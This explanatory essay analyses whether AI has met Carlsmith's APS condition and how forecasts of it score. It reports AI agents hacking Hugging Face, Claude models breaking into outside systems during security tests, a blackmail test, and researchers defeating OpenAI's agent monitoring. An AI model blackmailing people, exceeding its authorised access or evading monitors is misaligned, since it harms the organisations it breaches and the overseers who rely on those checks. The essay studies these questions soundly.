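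Usefulness alone would not have led to this design, though. A shopping agent needs to know about prices, shops and delivery dates, but it could do most of its job without understanding what happens when someone loses control of a company. Today's shopping agents can explain that anyway because they run on general models that learned from a vast range of human writing, as Carlsmith's remark about internet text anticipated. Developers found it cheaper to adapt one broad model to many tasks than to build a narrow planner for each.

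He was less accurate about the order of events. He sketched a route in which developers would train planners with a broad picture of the world, perhaps by having many agents compete or by something like evolution, and then adapt them to particular jobs. In practice, models first learned a broad picture of the world from text, and most of their training in how to act came afterwards.

Planning that arose as a by-product of text prediction played a smaller part. Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line, which fits Carlsmith's description well, but planning a line of verse is much simpler than planning a week's work. If text prediction alone had produced good agents, companies would not have needed so much further training to get them.

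The modular alternative has also appeared, but in a form that does little to support Carlsmith's doubt. OpenAI now routes a dot's tasks to different models to save computing power, and the most powerful version of ChatGPT can run several agents in parallel on parts of a job. The modules are mostly general-purpose models that can plan by themselves, and they look quite unlike the narrow components of Carlsmith's automated chief executive.

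### From incentives for agents to incentives for APS systems

The success of Muse and Dots shows that people want software that carries out plans, but not that they want software with all three APS properties. Most errands don't require outperforming the best humans or understanding much about power. OpenAI's routing system suggests that the consumer market often rewards cheaper models that are good enough over more capable ones.

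Demand for superhuman skill is easier to find in professional work. A bank looking for security flaws in its own network has reason to want a tool better than the best human attacker, since criminals might get the same tool. A drug company would pay for a researcher better than any it could hire. OpenAI's $500 plan includes a faster version of its flagship model, so at least some customers will pay a lot for more than basic competence.

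Few customers would ask for strategic awareness, but Carlsmith's definition of incentives doesn't require them to. If strategically aware models are the cheapest way to automate research or security work, there are incentives to build them, just as there are incentives to build flammable tables if those are the cheapest to make. This argument is good as long as general models remain the cheapest option. A developer could try to remove the relevant knowledge from a model, but that would be hard to do without making the model worse at its job. An agent that negotiates with suppliers needs knowledge of what each side can threaten or offer, and most knowledge about power is of that kind.

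The market of 2026 is incomplete evidence for the premise, which is conditional on APS systems being feasible. If they aren't feasible yet, today's incentives are only a guide to what people will want when they are. By then, a system that narrowly fails the definition might be more competitive than an APS system. For example, it might plan very well inside one company's software but have only a crude model of anything outside it. Someone with Thorstad's view could accept everything about Muse and Dots and still expect this. But general models have been displacing narrow ones in much of the work that agents do, so the premise looks more likely now than it did in 2021.

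### Specialised tools, non-agentic AI and attempts to slow down

Some of the most valuable AI systems still don't act as agents. Two developers at Google DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins but doesn't pursue goals in the world. Systems like this show that some important scientific work doesn't require planning, as Carlsmith suspected. There is still an incentive to automate the rest of a scientist's job, including deciding which proteins to study and what to do with the results. An agent can also use a specialised program as a tool, which makes the agent more valuable.

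A more direct challenge comes from researchers who want to build powerful AI that isn't agentic. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with both taking account of their uncertainty. The system could speed up research and help control agents by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm.

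If a question-answering system without goals could do most of the valuable work, there would be less incentive to build APS systems. Carlsmith's argument about prediction is one reason to doubt this. A question-answerer would probably do better if it chose its own experiments and lines of inquiry, and choosing them well looks a lot like planning. Bengio and colleagues are trying to get the benefits of agents without giving the system goals, but nobody has yet shown that this works at the level of the best agents. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to pursue the idea with donated money, which suggests serious concern about agents but not yet much commercial demand for the alternative.

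Others would allow agents but limit their independence. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. Approval steps like those in Dots roughly fit this position. They limit what an agent does unsupervised, but do little to reduce the incentive to make it more capable.

OpenAI has also held back voluntarily. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. But OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, during the pause, using the existing GPT-6 Astra. Less than a day earlier, it had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI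 takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). OpenAI was willing to delay its most advanced work for safety while it continued to release agents based on models it already had.

An eleven-day pause is poor evidence that incentives are weak, since a company with no strong reason to train a model would not need to announce that it had stopped. But the pause counts against the idea that incentives alone determine what companies do, which Dung's argument comes close to assuming.

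Laws could do more, because they can change the incentives. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. If it did, American companies would face penalties for building systems that customers would still want to buy, and developers elsewhere might see an opportunity to sell them.

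As precedents for such restraint, Carlsmith pointed out that the US and other countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Someone looking only at the incentives would have expected more of both. He thought frightening AI failures might provoke a similar response, including large-scale bans that would seem out of the question beforehand.

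## Has the APS condition been met?

No publicly known AI system clearly meets the whole APS definition, although several meet parts of it. Most of the doubt is about advanced capability. AI has beaten the best humans at proving theorems and at persuading people in text conversations, but it is unclear how much power those skills bring by themselves. Hacking and political campaigning clearly bring power, but nobody has shown that AI, with almost no help, does either better than the best people.

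The best-supported answer is therefore "partly", but yes and no are both defensible. One can argue that AI systems already qualify if "some set of tasks" is taken literally, or that they fall well short if the test is whether they could threaten human control, which was Carlsmith's reason for writing the definition. Hardly anyone has published a verdict in Carlsmith's terms, so each case below is partly a reconstruction, supported by people who were writing about AGI or catastrophic risk.

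### Does any one system have all three properties?

An APS system must have all three properties at once, but much of the evidence for them comes from different models. Internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI proved the theorems, GPT-6 Astra took over the simulated company network, and the clearest signs of strategic awareness came from 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4. Models that each have only some of the properties don't make an APS system unless they are connected.

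This matters less because most of these models are general-purpose. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, outdid professional canvassers at raising money and can also handle long software tasks. It belongs to the same line of models as Claude Opus 4, which took part in Anthropic's blackmail test, so it would be surprising if it understood less about power. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network and also ran OpenAI's personal agents when they launched.

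The definition also doesn't require a system to use its best skill and its understanding of power on the same task. A model could qualify by outperforming the best hackers on one task and planning a difficult negotiation on another. But Carlsmith's purpose suggests a closer connection. A model whose only superhuman skill was proving theorems would get little help from that skill in seeking power, however well it understood the uses of power.

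Several AI systems working together can count as a single system, so a developer could connect a good planner to a specialist that beats the best humans. But people can't be among the main parts, because Carlsmith counts a group made up largely of people, such as a company or a nation, as human. A team of hackers that uses AI for most of its work is therefore not an APS system, even if the team as a whole plans, understands power and outperforms every rival.

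The timelines premise is about what people can build, so unreleased models count too. One convincing example would prove the premise, but testing existing models can't show that nobody knows how to build a better one.

The evidence is thinnest for strategic awareness. *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by Chai and Railton (2025, updated July 2026), describes language models' ability to reason about what-if questions as still relatively shallow. That could count against today's models, because Carlsmith's test for strategic awareness consists of such questions. Chai and Railton also note that people set most of the goals AI agents pursue, but Carlsmith's definition allows for that.

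### The case for yes

Carlsmith set the capability standard low on purpose. He explained in a footnote that he was aiming for a level of capability necessary for a system to be dangerous, rather than sufficient. He doubted that any threshold could be both. So today's systems could meet the standard even if they seem fairly harmless.

On this view, persuasion may be enough to meet the condition. It is on Carlsmith's list, and AI has beaten champion debaters at it while holding whole conversations without help. The systems that can do this are general models, which also plan in other tasks and contain a good deal of knowledge about influence over people. A single 14-minute conversation brings little power, but software can hold a million at once.

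People who think AGI has already arrived come closest to this position in print. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that AGI had more or less arrived with Claude Opus 4.5. At the very least, Ball thought, the model fitted OpenAI's own description of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Conffab's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a repost of an essay from February, argues that it does, starting from Alan Turing's idea of testing whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. The consultancy Forrester also says AGI is here, but calls it "just barely competent".

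These claims are weaker evidence that the APS condition has been met than one might expect. AI that matched ordinary people at everything would have human-level intelligence, but it would not have advanced capability unless it also beat the best people at something. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* defines AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. It predicts that AGI will develop in stages, from competent to independent to strategic, and perhaps to superintelligent. If AI has reached only the first stage, Forrester's AGI might lack the strategic ability needed to meet Carlsmith's definition.

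Forrester's complaint about moving goalposts favors the view that APS systems exist. When AI passes a test, people can be tempted to decide that the test never mattered. Carlsmith wrote his definition in 2021, before anyone knew which skills AI would master first. It would be unfair to make it stricter now just because text persuasion and theorem-proving turned out to be less alarming than they sounded.

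The problem is that anyone can define a task as narrowly as they like. A pocket calculator beats every engineer at long division, and engineering brings power, but nobody would say calculators have advanced capability. Carlsmith's examples are whole kinds of work, so a task doesn't count merely because it is a small part of something that brings power.

### The case for partly

A single set of tasks has to meet all three of Carlsmith's requirements for advanced capability. The table applies them to narrow and broad versions of three kinds of work. The last column is a judgement, because Carlsmith did not say how much power counts as significant.

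| Task | Beats the best humans? | Almost fully automates it? | Brings significant power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving or refuting a given statement | Yes | Nearly | Doubtful |
| Mathematical research, including the choice of questions | Not shown | No | Sometimes |
| Changing someone's mind in a text conversation | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, unless repeated on a huge scale |
| Running a political campaign | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
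| Taking over a simulated network with no active defenders | Not shown | Yes | Only if the skill carries over to real networks |
| Breaking into well-defended real networks | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |

No row clearly meets all three requirements. Narrowly defined tasks are easier to automate but bring less power, while broadly defined ones bring power but either still need people or haven't been tested with AI. Mass persuasion comes close. Millions of people already use Meta's Muse, but they use it for errands, and the weak results of covert persuasion give reason to doubt that it could easily sway them.

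AI research may be another task on which AI systems fall just short of the condition. It matters more than most tasks because a company that automated it could use the automated research to improve its other AI systems. Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for how far its models automate this work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed that threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR had access to extensive non-public data for this judgement.

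Outsiders can check little of this evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic was worried about helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

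Claude leads 26 percent of AI development tasks at Anthropic, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The figure doesn't show how much help Claude needed on those tasks, but it suggests that people still do a large share of the work and that it is not close to full automation.

Cotra's view of AGI is broadly similar. In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, she rejected Ball's claim about Claude Opus 4.5 at the start of 2026 and called for clearer milestones. Her argument was about AGI and doesn't commit her to a view about APS. But much of what she wanted from a milestone would also help in judging whether the APS condition has been met, starting with agreement on what counts as a task.

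A system that meets most of a definition still doesn't meet it, so for the timelines premise "partly" means "not on present evidence". "Partly" is still more informative than a plain no. Chai and Railton prefer to rate an agent separately on several abilities, including planning, learning and acting without outside control, instead of ranking all agents on one scale. Rated this way, today's models would be very uneven, with some abilities well above the standard for an APS system and others below it.

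There may also be no clear moment when AI meets the APS condition. A contributor to a forum discussion, *AGI is Here*, borrows the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to hikers climbing into a cloud, who can't say exactly when they entered it. That may not matter, as long as they rope themselves together in time. This is sensible advice about safety, but it doesn't help score forecasts of when APS AI would arrive.

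### The case for no

If no current system could come close to threatening human control, one could argue that the definition is too broad and that the condition Carlsmith cared about remains unmet.

*Not all capabilities will be created equal* offers one account of what is missing. It ties existential risk to agents that surpass humans in the strategic skills of world-class chief executives, military officers and statesmen. Such agents would have to predict how people and groups will behave, build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years, adapting as circumstances change. AI has done well at persuasion, which is one of these skills. But agents can finish a week's programming about half the time, and they haven't yet shown that they can carry out a plan over years.

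Even people who are very worried about AI tend to place the most dangerous systems in the future. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thought that AI agents smarter than any living person might exist within a couple of years. Amodei warned in September that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Both warnings imply that AI could not do these things yet, but a system could meet the APS condition with far less ability.

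Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) provide more direct evidence in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended aims was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

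Low risk counts against APS only if it comes from a lack of ability. A superhuman strategist that was loyal or securely confined would also pose little risk, but it would still be an APS system. METR thought the low risk came mostly from a lack of ability, and gave much less credit to safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well.

The review was fairly quick and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. METR called that report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

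It also matters which abilities were limited. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic begins its case for low risk by claiming that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, presumably meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. A model could outperform the best human hackers, and so have advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense, but still be unable to hide its actions from the company that runs it. METR's judgement is therefore good evidence that the July models could not threaten human control, but weaker evidence that they failed to meet the definition.

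Claude Opus 4.6 is a reasonable candidate for an APS system on the most generous reading of the definition, because of its success at fundraising. Yet METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) described the risk from it as very low but not negligible. Counting Opus 4.6 as an APS system therefore means accepting, as Carlsmith did, that the definition includes systems that are nearly harmless by themselves.

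People who answer no can also set the standard too high. Carlsmith's stated purpose requires only that power-seeking by such systems, taken together, would be worth taking seriously as a possible route to disempowering humanity, not that a system could do so today. Many copies of a model can run at once, so the risk from all of them together is greater than the risk from one. When a company publishes a long argument that its models won't cause a catastrophe this way, and outside experts review it, both are evidently taking the possibility seriously.

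### Models released since July

If METR was reassured mainly by the models' limited abilities, that reassurance weakens as models improve. On METR's latest trend, the tasks that models can complete would have become about two and a half times as long between 15 July and 5 December. This is a rough calculation about one kind of work, but it shows how quickly a judgement based on limited ability can go out of date. One limitation Anthropic listed for its July assessment was that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

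The largest known change is in hacking, where OpenAI has classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181*. METR's October review covered only Anthropic's models, not Astra. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, but doesn't seem to have published a similar judgement about catastrophic risk from the Astra models or the Claude models released in November.

Real incidents show that some of these skills work outside simulations. Benton described how hundreds of OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about that incident. Benton also thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

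Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but an error had connected them to the internet. The models were able to break into real systems, but they mistakenly believed they were in a simulation, so the incidents are poor evidence that they wanted power over anyone. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, though its first, much smaller search had missed one of the four.

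The absence of worse incidents is reassuring only if people would have noticed them. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring earlier in the year. The case that the APS condition has not been met was therefore stronger in July than it is in December, though nothing public shows that a released model could keep real power against determined opposition.

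### Harm that doesn't need an APS system

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is less afraid of AI acting for itself than of people using it to oppress, hurt and kill others. A government could supply the planning and strategic awareness itself and use AI only for a skill its staff lacked, such as breaking into a rival's power grid. Carlsmith counts groups made up largely of people as human, so the government and its software together would not be an APS system. Such a disaster could therefore happen while the timelines premise was still false.

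The danger is different in practice when people do the planning instead of the AI. People can closely direct only so many AI systems, and an AI with no plans of its own won't resist being taken away from them. A government also has officials who can refuse orders or leak them. But this danger could arrive earlier, because the AI needs only one of Carlsmith's three properties.

Software could also do great damage while falling just short of the definition. A hacking agent might plan very well inside computer networks and shut down a country's hospitals, even with no real model of how governments respond to attacks. So the arrival of APS systems shouldn't be treated as the point at which AI becomes dangerous, and an argument that they haven't arrived shouldn't be reassuring.

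### What would change each answer?

A fair hacking contest would be especially useful because it could change several people's minds. Leading human teams and AI agents would attack the same actively defended network, with the same starting access and time. If the AI won without help, someone who now says "partly" should accept that AI has advanced capability, since hacking would meet all three requirements. If the human teams won easily, someone who says yes would have to rely on theorems and text conversations, where the power gained is doubtful.

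Anyone who thinks the condition has been met should also reconsider if researchers change a model's internal representation of being switched off in many kinds of task and its plans stay the same. That would suggest the model can talk about shutdown but doesn't take it into account when it acts.

For those who say the condition has been "partly" met, one complete example outside hacking would be enough to show that it has been fully met. An AI system might choose its own research questions and produce a series of papers rated in blind review above the work of leading scientists. Or it might run campaigns from start to finish and beat the best professionals repeatedly, since one win could be luck.

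The main evidence that the condition has not been met is that evaluators attribute low risk to AI systems' limited ability. That evidence would be gone if METR or a similar group concluded that risk was still low only because of safeguards or good behaviour. An incident in which agents obtained money or computers and kept them despite serious efforts to stop them would be stronger evidence that the condition has been met. Rather than waiting for such an incident, it would be safer to give agents control of an isolated network and have a skilled team try to remove them.

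## How well have the forecasts done so far?

Nobody can properly score the forecasts of the timelines premise yet. If the premise counted as true today, Soares and the superforecasters would have done well and Wallace badly. But scoring it early favours people who gave high odds, because it could come true any day but can't turn out false until 2070. People, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress in many of the shorter-range forecasts that have come due.

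### The scores if the premise counts as true

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single event, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 65 percent to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens.

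The table shows what some of the forecasts would score under each outcome. The "true" column is hypothetical for now, because today's AI systems seem to meet the APS definition only partly.

| Forecaster | Odds by 2070 (%) | Score if true | Score if false in 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
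| Kokotajlo | 77 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | 80 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Soares | 85 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Because the scores cover only one event, the ranking follows the order of the probabilities. Anonymous 2, who gave more than 99 percent, would beat everyone in the table, but may have read the definition loosely. The superforecasters also had the advantage of answering later, after the release of ChatGPT. Their earlier median, 67.5 percent in September 2022, would score 0.11, almost the same as Carlsmith's.

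If a forecaster believes the chance is p but states f, they should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)². This is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. If that probability is exactly right, their expected score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for Wallace, 0.13 for Soares and 0.23 for Carlsmith.

A score of 0.81 would therefore be nine times worse than Wallace should have expected. But anyone who says 10 percent should expect to score 0.81 one time in ten, and a single event can't show whether this was that one time or a bad forecast. We would need many of Wallace's 10 percent forecasts to check whether about a tenth of them came true. Metaculus could calculate a meaningful average score for its yes/no questions about AI because it had asked a lot of them. The average was 0.207, and Metaculus disputed a claim that this was near chance.

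### Why early scoring favours high odds

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. A visitor from 2035 asks you whether people will find alien life before 2040, and will mark your answer. You should say yes, because a "no" would not yet be certain in 2035. Similarly, if anyone marks the timelines premise in 2026, they can only mark it true. If the reviewers had known they would be scored this way, they should all have said 100 percent.

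Some questions are biased towards "no". Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, which could resolve "no" at any time but "yes" only in 2026.

Lehmann (2025) calls this distortion the surprisingly-early bias. One example in the paper, *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, is a set of 30-year earthquake forecasts that the US Geological Survey published in 2008. In one part of California, the survey put the chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 at less than 10 percent. The Ridgecrest earthquakes struck there in 2019, with magnitudes up to 7.1. Judged by the earthquakes so far, the survey's odds look too low, but the forecasts for places that have had no large earthquake run until 2038.

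Even a forecaster who knew the exact odds of every event would look bad if scored before all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann simulated such a forecaster for 100,000 events and checked the forecasts at ten points in time. The odds seemed systematically too low until the last deadline had passed.

The effect also appears in real data. Of 2,018 resolved events on Metaculus, only 35 had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points. The distortion is far larger for forecasts of the timelines premise, because all of them have deadlines still in the future.

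### What the odds for 2070 imply about 2026

Looking at what each forecast implied about the years that have already passed can reduce the problem, but it requires an assumption about timing. Lehmann mentions a simple one for the earthquakes, that the risk is the same every year. None of the APS forecasters proposed this model, and it is only an illustration here.

Carlsmith's April 2021 draft gave a 65 percent chance of APS AI by the start of 2070. If the yearly chance is constant, that implies about 2 percent a year, or 11 percent by December 2026, after about 5.6 of the 48.7 years. The formula is 1 − (1 − P)ˢ, where P is the chance by the deadline and s is the fraction of the time that has passed, here 0.115.

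The next table does the same for three other forecasts, measuring from April 2021 for the reviewers and from May 2023 for the superforecasters. Kokotajlo's row uses a different assumption, explained below.

| Forecaster | Implied odds by December 2026 (%) | Score if met by then | Score if not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 1 | 0.98 | below 0.01 |
| Carlsmith | 11 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Good Judgment superforecasters | 12 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
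| Soares | 20 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Kokotajlo | about 30 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

On these assumptions, everyone, including Soares, would be surprised if APS systems existed in 2026. He would score 0.02 on the original question because he was right to expect them by 2070, even though he hadn't expected them this early. Their arrival would still be good evidence for his general view over Wallace's, because arrival by now is about 16 times as likely on his curve as on Wallace's (before rounding). If APS systems haven't arrived, Wallace is slightly ahead, but the scores are so close that six years without them would be only weak evidence about who is right.

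Kokotajlo's median was 2030, so he thought most of the chance would come early, and a constant yearly chance doesn't fit his forecast. Applied to his 77 percent by 2070, it would imply only 16 percent by now. Spreading the first 50 percent evenly over the years to 2030 gives about 30 percent by December 2026. With that figure, he would do best of the five if APS systems are already feasible, and worst if they aren't. His 2070 forecast was lower than Soares's, so on that question alone Soares would do better than him if APS systems are already feasible, and worse if they aren't.

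The model fits Carlsmith's forecast better. It puts his probability of APS AI by 2030 at 17 to 19 percent, depending on whether "by 2030" means the start or the end of the year. In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo put it at about 20 percent. Wallace's actual probability curve may have started below 1 percent, since he expected that building APS systems would first require a better understanding of AI motivation.

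### When the wording decides the score

Forecasts can also be compared fairly only if everyone answered the same question. The superforecaster Dan Mayland warns in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that with a badly defined question "you might get 100 people forecasting 100 different questions." The APS forecasts have this problem. Aschenbrenner seems to have meant AI that could keep up a deception for years. If so, his 25 percent could still be a good forecast of what he meant, even if a system that meets a less demanding definition of APS exists.

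Garfinkel also meant something stricter by "planning" than Carlsmith did. Someone who judges today's AI generously might therefore conclude that Carlsmith's forecast has come true while Garfinkel's is still open.

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes how experts try to write unambiguous, measurable questions for forecasting tournaments, and points out that real situations are messier. Even a carefully written question can have a misleading result.

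In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Each is a mathematical problem with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert gave a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

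On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The problem had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code and has passed several independent checks, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages.

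The panel's question hasn't resolved, though, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute has called the proof historic but says that mathematicians must understand it and that checking by computer is not enough.

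Because of the two-year wait, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve "no". The experts' forecast of 10 percent will then score an excellent 0.01, even though AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem more than a year before the deadline. Mayland had noticed the rule and gave 2 percent for 2027, but 40 percent for 2030. Even 2030 may be too early. The only solution accepted so far is for the Poincaré conjecture, and the institute announced that prize seven years after the solution was published.

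The Clay Mathematics Institute decides whether a Millennium Prize Problem has been solved, but nobody has the job of deciding when the timelines premise has come true. A score for the premise would therefore depend on who judged it as well as on what AI could do.

### AI forecasts that have come due

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a cleaner test. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the odds participants gave to four AI results. These include scores on three benchmarks: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

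| Result | Superforecasters' odds (%) | Experts' odds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| *Average* | *9.7* | *24.6* |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The Olympiad result is weaker evidence of this than the three benchmark results, because forecasters were predicting the year of the first gold medal. If AI had taken until 2040 to win one, the question wouldn't be in this table, so including it introduces the same bias toward surprisingly early results. The benchmark questions don't have this problem, because the scores could just as easily have come in below the forecasts as above them. But all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models,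 so the forecasting errors are not independent.

The forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. Over all 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasters showed the same weakness in an earlier series of contests. Between 2021 and 2023, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked people to predict scores on MATH and other benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

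The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were also wrong about the price of computing power, which matters more directly for long-range forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results, the actual price was already outside their 90 percent confidence interval. Cotra's price forecast was also wrong, but closer. Using the superforecasters' estimates of prices, spending and efficiency in her model moves its median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, but at least one of those estimates was a bad forecast.

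People who follow AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, most of them early in their careers. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
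| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were very close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The large misses were on hacking and revenue. Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings rose. Those three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50 percent each time. The question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

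Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo, after publishing *AI 2027*, wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. Forecasters, especially generalists, have often underestimated AI, but adding the same correction to every forecast would make some of them worse.

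### How much this record says about APS systems

The record is most relevant to the advanced capability part of the definition. Mathematics and hacking are close to the work on Carlsmith's list, and AI improved at both faster than most of these forecasters expected. That is a reason to expect AI to meet this part of the definition earlier than a typical 2022 forecast would suggest. There is no comparable record for strategic awareness, because nobody seems to have made a scorable, dated forecast of when AI would use an understanding of power in its plans.

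Benchmark scores also leave out much of what makes APS systems hard to forecast. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real research, which involves millions of lines of code. A forecaster could predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about when AI will almost fully automate research.

This may be why, in the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil, for example, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what high scores mean, so good predictions of next year's scores can't settle their disagreement.

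The errors matter most for forecasts that depend on the pace of progress. If someone gave low odds for 2070 because they expected slow improvement, and their forecasts of MATH scores and computing prices were wrong, they have good reason to raise those odds. The tournament superforecasters' 13 percent for AGI by 2070 seems open to doubt for this reason, since the same group made both the short-term forecasts and the long-term one. Wallace's 10 percent is less affected, because he doubted that people could build APS systems without understanding their motivations, and higher benchmark scores don't resolve that doubt.

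The Good Judgment panel already puts the chance of APS AI by 2070 at 80 percent. If its members share the usual tendency of superforecasters to underestimate AI, correcting for it would raise that figure. But a tendency to guess too low on one-year or three-year questions may not carry over to a 47-year one. Someone who expects AI to reach a given level in 2035, when it actually does so in 2028, is seven years off but still right that it happens by 2070.
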